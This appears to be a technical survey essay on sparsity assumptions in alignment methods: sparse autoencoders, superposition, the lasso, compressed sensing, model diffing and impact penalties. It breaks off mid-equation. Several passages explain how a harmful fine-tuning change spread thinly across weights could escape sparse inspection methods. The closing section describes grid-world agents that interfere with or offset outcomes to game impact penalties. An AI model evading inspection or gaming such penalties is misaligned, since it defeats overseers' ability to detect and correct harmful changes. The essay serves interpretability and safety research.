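# Sparsity assumptions in AI alignment methods, from impact penalties to sparse model diffs

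## What sparsity means and which alignment methods assume it

A list of numbers is sparse if most of its entries are zero. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, rely on sparsity in several places, often without using the word. Those who want an agent to avoid side effects assume that a well-behaved agent changes few things that people care about. Those who study the inside of language models look for a concept in a handful of units, correct a fact by changing the model in one place, or describe the effect of further training as a short list of differences. Sparsity is useful because a person can check a short list but not a billion small changes. However, a harmful change may consist of slight shifts in thousands of places, each too small for the method to detect.

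### Sparse, low-rank and local

Two common measures of sparsity are L0, the number of non-zero entries in a list, and L1, the sum of the entries' absolute values. According to *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016), L0 is the most straightforward measure, but L1 often replaces it in practice. One reason is that real measurements are seldom exactly zero, and L0 counts an entry of 0.001 the same as an entry of 1,000. Another is that minimizing L0 generally requires searching through combinations of entries, which is impractical for long lists.

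L1 is an imperfect substitute for counting non-zero entries. The lists (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have an L1 of 4, although the first has one non-zero entry and the second has four. L1 only favours sparse answers when something else fixes the answer's size. If we compare (2, 0, 0, 0) with (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same Euclidean length, the sparse list has the lower L1, at 2 rather than 4. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) is dense because it has many small entries and none dominates. Equal entries are the least sparse case on the Gini index, a measure that *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) recommends.

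Whether a change is sparse also depends on the basis, meaning the set of coordinates that describe it. If two units in a network each go up by 1, the change is (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one axis measures how much both units go up together, and the other measures how much one goes up while the other goes down. In these coordinates the same change is (1.41, 0), so L0 drops from 2 to 1. The same rotation turns a change to the first unit alone from (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which raises L0 from 1 to 2. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rotation to show that two concepts can be perfectly separate inside a network while every unit responds to both.

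People often confuse sparsity with two other properties. A table of numbers (a matrix) is low-rank if a few directions suffice to build all its rows:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

The matrix on the left has rank 1, because every row is the same, and it has no zeros. The matrix on the right has six zeros out of nine entries and the highest rank possible for its size. A matrix with a single non-zero entry is both sparse and low-rank, so *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2009), which splits a matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part, has to assume that the low-rank part is not itself sparse. Chandrasekaran and Sanghavi (2009) face the same ambiguity in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*.

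A change is local if its non-zero entries are close together, for example in one layer of a network. Rewriting every number in one layer is local but dense within that layer, while altering one number in each of forty layers is sparse but not local.

### What there is to be sparse in a language model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Current models have billions of them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they differ for every input. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to give it a new skill or style. It changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations.

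For each token, the model carries a long vector, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Attention, one part of the layer, brings in information from other tokens. The other part, the feed-forward network or MLP, consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result back into the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

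Neurons are a more natural basis than the coordinates of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains why with a thought experiment on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. If you apply a random invertible transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that read them, the model computes the same outputs with completely different coordinates, so there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean something. This doesn't work on neurons, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own value. The paper therefore calls the neurons a privileged basis. Concepts are more likely to line up with neurons as a result, but this isn't guaranteed.

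### Superposition

Many neurons do not line up with a single concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. Elhage and colleagues' explanation for such neurons is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept a direction of its own and letting the directions overlap. (Researchers in this field usually say "feature" for a concept that a network represents.)

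"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated superposition in very small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

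Shi and colleagues work out a smaller case exactly. Two features, each either on (1) or off (0), are stored as the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that only the first is on, and a negative $h$ means that only the second is. The features are misread only when both are on, because $h$ is then 0 and both look off. If each is independently on with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, and the expected squared error over both features is $2p^2$. A network that stored the first feature correctly and always guessed "off" for the second would have an expected squared error of $p$. For features that are on 5% of the time, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. Sharing is worse when $p$ is above 50%. The readout has to be nonlinear, because the best linear formula recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

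Superposition is therefore itself a sparsity claim, with a stated basis. On any one input, few features are active, so the activations are sparse when written in feature directions, even if most neurons are non-zero. (There are more such directions than dimensions, so mathematicians would speak of an overcomplete dictionary rather than a basis.)

Researchers dispute how far this describes real language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalize from their toy networks. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis, and estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B (counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately) have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes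 two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons.

Part of the disagreement is about what "few" means. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stop its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model is therefore sparser by share, but a person would have about twenty times as many neurons to read. This is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because there could be far too many neurons to read even if each one were perfectly readable.

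### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and few of them are active at a time, it should be possible to find them by looking for a sparse description of the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to do this. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, introduced, an activation vector $x$ goes through two steps:

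$$
c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top}c
$$

Each row of the matrix $M$ is one learned direction, or latent. The first step measures how strongly each latent is present, adds an offset $b$, and replaces negative results with zero (this is what ReLU does). The result $c$ is the code. The second step rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents in the proportions that the code gives. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimize

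$$
\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1
$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the code times a constant $\alpha$, which the researcher picks. Every row of $M$ has length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by making the latents longer and the code smaller. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. For example, Bricken and colleagues focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

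The loss determines which changes an SAE can miss. Suppose, for simplicity, that the latents are orthogonal and that an activation contains an amount $a$ of one of them. If the SAE gives that latent the value $c$, its loss is $(a-c)^2+\alpha c$, which is smallest at $c = a-\alpha/2$, or at zero if $a$ is at most $\alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, an amount of 1 comes out as 0.9. But if an activation of the same length contains 0.1 of each of a hundred latents, they all come out as zero. If the hundred always vary together, training can instead find the single direction that combines them, and the amount along that direction is 1. So a change spread thinly across neurons may be easy to detect with an SAE, but one spread thinly across the SAE's own latents is lost in the reconstruction error.

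Later designs avoid the shrinking of 1 to 0.9. Shi and colleagues describe one, TopK, that drops the penalty and keeps a chosen number of the largest entries in the code, so the researcher sets the code's sparsity directly. An SAE returns a sparse code whether or not the activations have a sparse structure. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose latents had barely moved from their random starting directions scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

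On one task, at least, the sparsity penalty does seem to have led to directions that the model uses. Cunningham and colleagues changed a name in a sentence and counted the latents they had to edit, in one layer of a small language model, to move its predictions to those for the changed sentence. They needed fewer edits than with principal components, a standard method that doesn't look for sparsity, and the advantage vanished when they trained the dictionary without the penalty ($\alpha = 0$). But SAEs also leave a good deal out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The neurons may also do as well without a second network, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026),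 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAEs.

### Five families of methods

Impact penalties are the furthest from language models. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent the reward

$$
r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})
$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline (such as the state if the agent had done nothing), $d$ measures the difference and $\beta$ sets the price. They relate this to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

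Describing impact penalties as a sparsity assumption is an interpretation, not their authors' own description, but the choice of basis matters here too. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that any action rearranges vast numbers of atoms and that hardly any of those changes matter to people. An agent's effects can therefore be few only in coordinates chosen with human concerns in mind. The choice of measure also matters. One proposal that Naiff and Goel review compares how well the agent could pursue each of a set of test goals after acting and after doing nothing, then adds up the absolute differences, which is an L1 distance. It gives ten small effects the same penalty as one effect ten times the size. They also give an example that penalizes only the largest single difference, so a slight change to everything gets almost no penalty.

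The other four families concern the inside of models. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from a few neurons. Localized editing changes the weights where a fact appears to be stored. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of parameters instead of all the weights, and researchers can then inspect what changed. The crosscoders discussed here are SAEs trained on two models at once, with one shared code and a separate decoder for each model. Comparing two models' internals this way is called model diffing.

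| Method family | Object assumed sparse | Basis | What the method does with the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalties | The difference an agent makes to the world | Chosen features of the world, reachable states or test goals | Subtracts a charge for the difference from the agent's reward |
| Sparse probing | The set of neurons that carry a concept | Neurons | Limits a classifier to a few neurons and tests how well it still detects the concept |
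| Localized editing | The part of the model that stores a fact | Layers and their weight matrices | Changes the weights there and leaves the rest alone |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and its diffs | The change in weights that a new task needs | Single weights, or a few directions per matrix | Trains only those numbers, or reads the change they made |
| Crosscoders | The difference between two models | Latents learned from both models | Picks out the latents that belong mainly to one model |

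The term "sparse" applies only loosely to two of these rows. The best-known editing methods add a rank-one matrix to the weights of a single layer. This change is local and low-rank, but it can alter every entry of the weight matrix. LoRA, the most common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is also low-rank and usually acts on many layers.

The methods also differ in why they need sparsity. Sparse probing assumes that a few neurons represent a concept, and localized editing assumes that a model stores a fact in one place. Experiments can refute either assumption.

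In impact penalties and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, sparsity is mainly an imposed constraint, for safety in the first case and to save memory and computing time in the second. A constraint can be judged by its drawbacks and by whether it holds, but not as true or false. It also isn't evidence that changes would be sparse without it. If a developer lets fine-tuning change only 1% of the weights, the result doesn't show how many would have changed without the limit.

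SAEs and crosscoders rest partly on a long-standing hypothesis, cited by Bricken and colleagues, that many natural variables are sparse, and partly on the hope that sparse descriptions are easier for people to read. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that sparsity is a good proxy for readability. They give the example of an SAE with one latent for words that begin with "e" and another for "elephant". Given enough pressure towards sparsity, the first latent stops responding to "elephant", because one active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. The code becomes sparser, but the label "begins with e" no longer describes the first latent accurately.

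## When mathematics says a sparse answer can be trusted

A sparse code from an SAE is not by itself evidence that the activations have sparse structure. Statisticians and signal-processing researchers, who faced the same problem long before SAEs existed, have proved that sparse methods find the right entries under certain conditions. It is often unclear whether a trained network meets those conditions, and some of them are impractical to check.

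### The bet on sparsity

Linear regression predicts an outcome $y$ from a table of predictors $X$ by giving each predictor a coefficient. If there are more predictors than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients usually fit the data perfectly. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimize

$$
\tfrac12\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1
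$$

The lasso combines squared error with an L1 penalty, as the SAE loss does. When the predictors are uncorrelated and have length 1, the lasso moves each ordinary least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping if it reaches zero. This is called soft-thresholding. With $\lambda=1$, the coefficients (3, 0.8, −0.4) become (2, 0, 0). Ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the coefficients instead, halves all three at a comparable setting and leaves none at zero.

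The lasso makes the coefficients it keeps too small, as also happens in an SAE. A common remedy is to use the lasso only to choose predictors, then refit their coefficients without the penalty. Shrinkage can be a more serious problem in crosscoders, because a latent that two models share may look as if only one of them has it.

Trevor Hastie, Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman justified the lasso with an argument they named the "bet on sparsity". The lasso can find the truth if it is sparse. If the truth is dense, there is too little data to estimate so many coefficients, so every method does badly and you lose little by using the lasso. Their simulations had 50 observations of 300 predictors. When 10 or 30 true coefficients were non-zero, the lasso predicted reasonably well and ridge regression poorly. When all 300 were non-zero, ridge regression did better than the lasso, but neither predicted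 well.

Two qualifications to this argument matter for SAEs. First, whether a problem counts as sparse depends on the amount of data and noise, since more data makes it possible to estimate more coefficients. Second, a larger dictionary of candidate predictors may allow a sparser description, but it also makes the right description harder to find.

Gelman (2013) likes the method but disputes the reasoning because, in the social-science problems he works on, no effect is exactly zero and the effects don't divide into a few large ones and many tiny ones. If the truth is a continuous mixture, there is no discrete model to recover, so failing to recover one is no loss. Sparse estimates can still be useful because they are quick to compute, easy to understand and fairly stable. In a comment on the post, Brendan O'Connor reported that when predicting with text, L1 sometimes did better on new data,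 but the L2 penalty of ridge regression often did better.

Gelman's defence of sparse estimates is less help to someone checking a model for a harmful change, who needs to know what actually changed and not just have a convenient approximation. The premise of the bet on sparsity, that "no method does well", also applies only to estimating the individual coefficients. Some other method might still be able to show that a dense change exists.

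### Recovering a sparse list from few measurements

The most impressive results in favour of sparsity come from compressed sensing. Suppose we want to recover a list $x$ of $n$ unknown numbers from $m$ measurements $y=Ax$, where each measurement is a weighted sum of the unknowns and $m$ is smaller than $n$. Infinitely many lists fit the measurements, so ordinary algebra can't recover $x$. If at most $k$ of the unknowns are non-zero, we could look for the sparsest list that fits, but this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Minimizing L1 instead is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

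Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, show when the shortcut gives the right answer. Let $S$ be the positions where $x$ is non-zero, and let $x+v$ be another list that fits the measurements, so that $Av=0$. Then

$$
\lVert x+v\rVert_1\;\ge\;\lVert x\rVert_1-\lVert v_S\rVert_1+\lVert v_{S^c}\rVert_1
$$

where $v_S$ is the part of $v$ inside $S$ and $v_{S^c}$ is the rest. The true list therefore has the lowest L1 if every such $v$ has more of its L1 outside $S$ than inside. When this is true for every set of $k$ positions, $A$ has the "null space property", and L1 recovers every $k$-sparse list exactly.

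Choosing the list with the lowest L1 can give a sparse answer that is wrong. Suppose the only measurement is $x_1+2x_2$. If the truth is (0, 1), the measurement is 2, and the lowest-L1 list that fits is (0, 1), which is correct. If the truth is (1, 0), the measurement is 1, and the lowest-L1 list that fits is (0, 0.5), which is just as sparse but wrong.

Random measurements avoid this problem. If we draw the entries of $A$ independently from a normal distribution, L1 recovers $x$ with high probability once $m$ is at least a constant times $k\log(n/k)$. For 10 non-zero entries among 10,000, $k\log(n/k)$ is about 69. For 1,000 non-zero entries it is about 2,300, and a list with no zeros needs all 10,000 measurements. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that recovery becomes less accurate only gradually as the measurements get noisier or the list gets further from exactly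 sparse. MRI images are approximately sparse in a suitable basis, and Bandeira and colleagues report that compressed sensing can in certain cases cut MRI data collection time by a factor of six or more.

### Conditions that are hard to check

The best-known condition on $A$ is the restricted isometry property. It requires $A$ to roughly preserve the length of every $k$-sparse list:

$$
(1-\delta)\lVert x\rVert_2^2\;\le\;\lVert Ax\rVert_2^2\;\le\;(1+\delta)\lVert x\rVert_2^2
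$$

The difference between two $k$-sparse lists has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so if the property holds for $2k$, two different $k$-sparse lists can't produce nearly the same measurements. According to *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (2009), a $\delta$ below 0.472 for $2k$ guarantees exact recovery, while Davies and Gribonval constructed examples where recovery fails at a $\delta$ of about 0.71.

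Computing $\delta$ for a given matrix is NP-hard, according to *Sparsity Pattern Recovery in Bernoulli-Gaussian Signal Model* (2010). Coherence, the largest overlap between any two columns of $A$, is easy to compute but gives a much weaker guarantee. *Explicit constructions of RIP matrices and related problems* (2010) shows that a coherence of $\mu$ implies restricted isometry with $\delta=(k-1)\mu$. When there are many more columns than measurements, $\mu$ can't be much smaller than $1/\sqrt m$, so this argument stops working when $k$ reaches about $\sqrt m$. For activations of 4,096 numbers, it could guarantee recovery of at most about 64 features at a time.

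Sparse recovery doesn't strictly require restricted isometry. *A Probabilistic and RIPless Theory of Compressed Sensing* (Candès and Plan, 2010) proves that recovery is also possible when measurements are drawn at random from an isotropic and incoherent distribution. Isotropy means, roughly, that the measurements cover all directions equally on average. Incoherence here means that no single measurement concentrates on a few entries of $x$. For example, a Fourier coefficient mixes every entry of a signal, so about $k\log n$ noisy Fourier coefficients are enough to recover $k$ spikes. Reading the signal at the same number of random positions would miss most of the spikes.

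In a language model, $y$ is the activation vector, the columns of $A$ are the feature directions, and $x$ is how strongly each feature is present. An obvious weakness of the analogy is that an engineer can choose measurements at random, whereas a model's feature directions come from training. Shi and colleagues point out that even well-separated directions can fail to determine $x$. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so having all three features on at equal strength gives the same $y$ as having none on. The same ambiguity arose with the two features that shared a single number.

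SAEs also use a weaker recovery method than the theorems assume. The L1 guarantee requires solving an optimization problem for each input, but a standard SAE computes its code with one linear map and a ReLU. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to $k^2$ to read off every combination of $k$ active features, while sparse optimization can do it with about $k\log(n/k)$.

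*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations where this difference should matter. The activations had 768 dimensions and about 60 active features out of 3,072. Leaving out constants, $k^2$ is 3,600, far more than 768, while $k\log(n/k)$ is about 236. The $k^2$ figure is only a rough guide, because the ReLU makes an SAE more than a linear map. A standard SAE learned the directions almost perfectly, but its code had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true feature strengths. When Choi and colleagues kept the directions and optimized the code separately for each input, the correlation rose to 0.98, which shows that the encoder had failed to extract information present in the activations.

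### Correlated features

Correlated predictors make the lasso's choice unstable. Suppose two predictors are identical and each has a true coefficient of 1. The coefficients (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all fit equally well and all have an L1 norm of 2, so the penalty doesn't distinguish between them. If the predictors are very similar but not identical, small random variations in the data determine which one the lasso favors, and a new sample may reverse the choice. Rosasco writes in *Sparsity Based Regularization* that keeping just one predictor from such a group may be good for compression but can be bad for interpretability.

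Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net in 2005 to remedy this instability. It adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, which is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for the other two, so it spreads the weight over the whole group. The drawback is a longer list. Researchers who look for a concept in a few neurons run into the same instability in real models.

The lasso can also choose the wrong predictors for a reason that more data doesn't fix. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two uncorrelated predictors, $y=x_1+x_2$, and a third predictor, a decoy, is $0.6x_1+0.6x_2$ plus independent noise. If we scale all three predictors to a variance of 1, each real predictor has a covariance of 1 with $y$, while the decoy has a covariance of 1.2. The decoy therefore enters the model first as we lower the penalty, and it stays in until the penalty reaches zero.

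The irrepresentable condition rules such cases out by requiring that, when we regress any irrelevant predictor on the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to less than 1. In the example they add up to 1.2. With 0.4 in place of 0.6 they would add up to 0.8, and the lasso would leave the decoy out, given enough data and a suitable penalty. But we can't check the condition without knowing which predictors are relevant, and that is what we use the lasso to find out. Concepts in text overlap a great deal, so we have no general reason to expect them to meet the condition.

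### When the features themselves are unknown

So far we have assumed that the matrix $A$ is known. An SAE has to learn both the feature directions and the code, which is called dictionary learning. A dictionary is identifiable if the data allow only one answer, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the directions.

Some theorems guarantee that a sparse answer is the true one, but they make strong assumptions. Choi and colleagues cite a proof that alternating between estimating the code and updating the dictionary recovers both, given enough data and a starting point close to the truth. Shi and colleagues cite a guarantee for one variant of the SAE, which assumes a particular model of how the activations arise. They also cite Cui and colleagues, who showed that in cases with exact solutions, SAEs recover the true features only if those features are extremely sparse. A low reconstruction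 error doesn't show that a dictionary is the true one, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data equally well.

Sometimes the wrong dictionary scores better on the training objective, as with the "elephant" latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. To see why, let $u$ be a direction for text in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), and let $v$ be a perpendicular direction that the network adds when the base64 text consists of digits. The activations are then either $u$ or $u+v$. A dictionary with latents for $u$ and $v$ reconstructs them with L1 penalties of 1 and 2. A dictionary with latents for $u$ and $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs them with penalties of 1 and about 1.41. The second is sparser, so training pushes towards it, even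 though the network built its activations from $u$ and $v$.

This explains feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues had seen this with base64. Splitting does not show that the network lacks a general concept of base64, because the SAE would split the concept either way. Dorrell also shows that if the dictionary could grow without limit, every distinct direction in the data would get its own latent. The number of latents for a concept therefore depends partly on the SAE size the researcher chose.

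Dorrell's conditions can also serve as a test. Real SAEs satisfied them on their training data, but increasingly failed them as the test data became less similar to it. The dictionary would therefore fit worst on unusual inputs, which is a problem for someone looking for bad behaviour there.

A more common test is to retrain an SAE from a different random starting point (a "seed") and compare the results. Choi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different dictionaries. Choi and colleagues also varied the number of features in artificial data whose true directions they knew. With 3,072 features, the average match between learned and true directions was 0.98 for both a standard SAE and a TopK SAE, where 1 is perfect. With 12,288 features, it fell to 0.37 for the standard SAE and 0.18 for the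 TopK SAE. The best match among 12,288 random directions would score roughly 0.15. Recovery also got worse when some features were much more common than others. Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which of these settings resembles a real model.

The paper's method, which optimizes the code for each input throughout training, recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, it improved agreement between seeds by 17.6% for dictionaries and 35.9% for codes, compared with the average of six kinds of SAE.

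In the artificial data, agreement between seeds also correlated strongly with recovery of the truth (0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes). However, the features in these data were active independently of one another, whereas in Dorrell's case one feature was active only alongside another. With base64, every seed might produce the same split dictionary. Runs that agree could therefore share a bias that comes from the objective, although disagreement does show that at least one run is wrong.

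### A causal argument that changes should be sparse

The conditions above concern whether a method can find a sparse answer. There is also an argument that changes really are sparse, at least when we describe them in the right way. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues proposed the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis in *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021). They describe a system as a set of mechanisms, each of which produces one variable from its direct causes. They hypothesize that small changes in the data usually come from changes in a few of these mechanisms, while the others stay the same.

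Suppose rain makes pavements wet, and the weather becomes rainier:

| Description | Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| From cause to effect | Chance of rain | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| | Chance of a wet pavement if it rains | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | Chance of a wet pavement if it doesn't | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| From effect to cause | Chance of a wet pavement | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| | Chance of rain if the pavement is wet | 0.69 | 0.86 |
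| | Chance of rain if the pavement is dry | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Both descriptions give the same probabilities for every combination of rain and wet pavement. The change alters one number in the causal description and all three in the reverse one. Its sparsity depends on the basis, as in the rotation of two units, but here we have a reason to prefer one basis.

A commenter on Gelman's post made the related argument that randomized experiments rely on some causal effects being exactly zero, so if everything affected everything, even experiments would tell us little. Gelman replied that in problems such as who knows whom, effects do differ a little between every combination of age, sex and place. Another commenter suggested that both could be right. Each person may respond to only a few things, but to different things in different situations, so a true model of the whole population needs many inputs.

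The same could be true of fine-tuning, where a change might involve a handful of features on any one input but thousands over all inputs. A bigger gap in the argument is that the hypothesis is about mechanisms in the world that produces the data. It would imply a sparse change in a network only if the network's parts corresponded to those mechanisms and training adjusted only the relevant parts, and it guarantees neither condition.

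### A dense change that nobody can locate

Betting on sparsity means assuming that dense problems can't be solved. That assumption is too pessimistic about detecting a change, but about right for locating one. Suppose we measure each of 10,000 coordinates once, with random noise of standard deviation 1, and the squares of the changes add up to 400.

A change consisting of four entries of size 10 is easy to find, because the largest of 10,000 noise values is typically about $\sqrt{2\log 10{,}000}\approx4.3$. Soft-thresholding at 4.3 reduces the four entries to about 5.7 and sets nearly everything else to zero.

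The change could instead consist of 10,000 entries of 0.2, whose squares also add up to 400. On average, only about 0.2 of the 10,000 measurements will then be above 4.3 or below −4.3, much the same as with no change, so soft-thresholding will usually return nothing. Lowering the threshold doesn't help. At a threshold of 2, about 498 entries remain, but noise alone would leave about 455, so the method returns a fairly short list that is mostly noise.

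The sum of squares does reveal the change. With noise alone, the squares of the 10,000 measurements add up to 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20{,}000}\approx141$. The change raises the expected total by 400, or about 2.8 standard deviations. Noise alone would produce a total that high about once in 400 attempts. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch the change about 87% of the time.

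A dense change can be detectable in total but practically impossible to locate. Suppose that only half of the coordinates had changed, by 0.28 each, which keeps the sum of squares at 400. Even if we knew all this and only had to say which half had changed, the best possible guess would be right for about 56% of the coordinates, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows that, in regression, the best test depends on how many of the $n$ coordinates have changed. If more than about $\sqrt{n}$ have changed, which is 100 here, the sum of squares is essentially the best test, under some conditions on the predictors. If fewer than about $n^{1/4}$ have changed, which is 10 here, looking for the largest entries is best. In between, neither test is optimal and both can fail completely.

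Donoho and Jin's *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* proposed a test for that middle range, called higher criticism. It counts how many entries exceed each possible threshold, compares each count with what noise alone would produce, and takes the largest excess, measured in standard deviations. As *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) explains, the user doesn't need to know how many entries have changed or by how much.

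*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) gives the boundary between what any test can and can't detect when $n$ is very large. Suppose that about $n^{1-\beta}$ entries shift by $\sqrt{2r\log n}$. For $r$ up to ¼, detection is possible if

$$
\beta<\tfrac12+r
$$

and higher criticism achieves it. With $n=10{,}000$, ten entries of about 2.15 lie exactly on this boundary. They are only half the size of the largest noise value, and about 160 noise entries exceed 2.15 as well. Their squares add up to just 46, a third of a standard deviation, so the sum of squares is useless. A slightly larger change would be detectable in principle for large $n$, but still hidden among the noise entries. So a change doesn't have to be dense to be detectable without being locatable.

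Two kinds of extra information would make the dense change easy to find. One is its direction. If we knew that every entry had gone up by the same amount, we could add up the 10,000 measurements. The total would be 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, which puts it 20 standard deviations from zero. In a basis that includes this direction, the change has a single nonzero entry, equal to 20.

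The other is repetition. If we measured everything 1,000 times and averaged the results, the noise would shrink to about 0.03, and each entry of 0.2 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. This only works for noise that varies between measurements. When researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning, much of the noise hiding a harmful change may come from thousands of harmless changes made by the same training. These changes are the same in every measurement, so averaging doesn't remove them.

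## Penalties on side effects, tested in simulated worlds

A reinforcement learning agent learns whichever behaviour earns it the most reward, so it has no reason to protect anything the reward leaves out. If an agent earns reward only for carrying a box across a room, it will walk into a vase that stands on the shortest path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then have to think of everything else the agent might damage. An impact penalty instead penalises changes to the world in general, so the designer doesn't have to list each kind of damage.

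Such a penalty has to add up many changes of different sizes, like a statistical test for a dense change. But the agent takes the penalty into account when choosing its actions, so if the penalty for some kind of harm is low, training will push the agent towards that harm whenever it helps with the task.

### Baseline, deviation and weight

The designer of an impact penalty has to choose a baseline, a measure of deviation from it and a weight.

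Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds in which simple baselines fail. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, eaten sushi counts as a change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt on its way to its goal. This is called interference. The inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, removes that incentive but creates another. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

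*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change incurs a penalty once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. But many effects are delayed, and this comparison misses them. If an agent places a vase on the belt, little has changed one step later, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The usual remedy is to simulate forward from both states, with the agent doing nothing in either simulation, and compare them at later times as well.

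Deviation measures mostly concern what the agent could still do. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$
R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\,\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}
$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan, $N_\pi(x;y)$ counts the steps it needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability over the set $S$ of all states, comparing the current state $s$ with the baseline $s'$:

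$$
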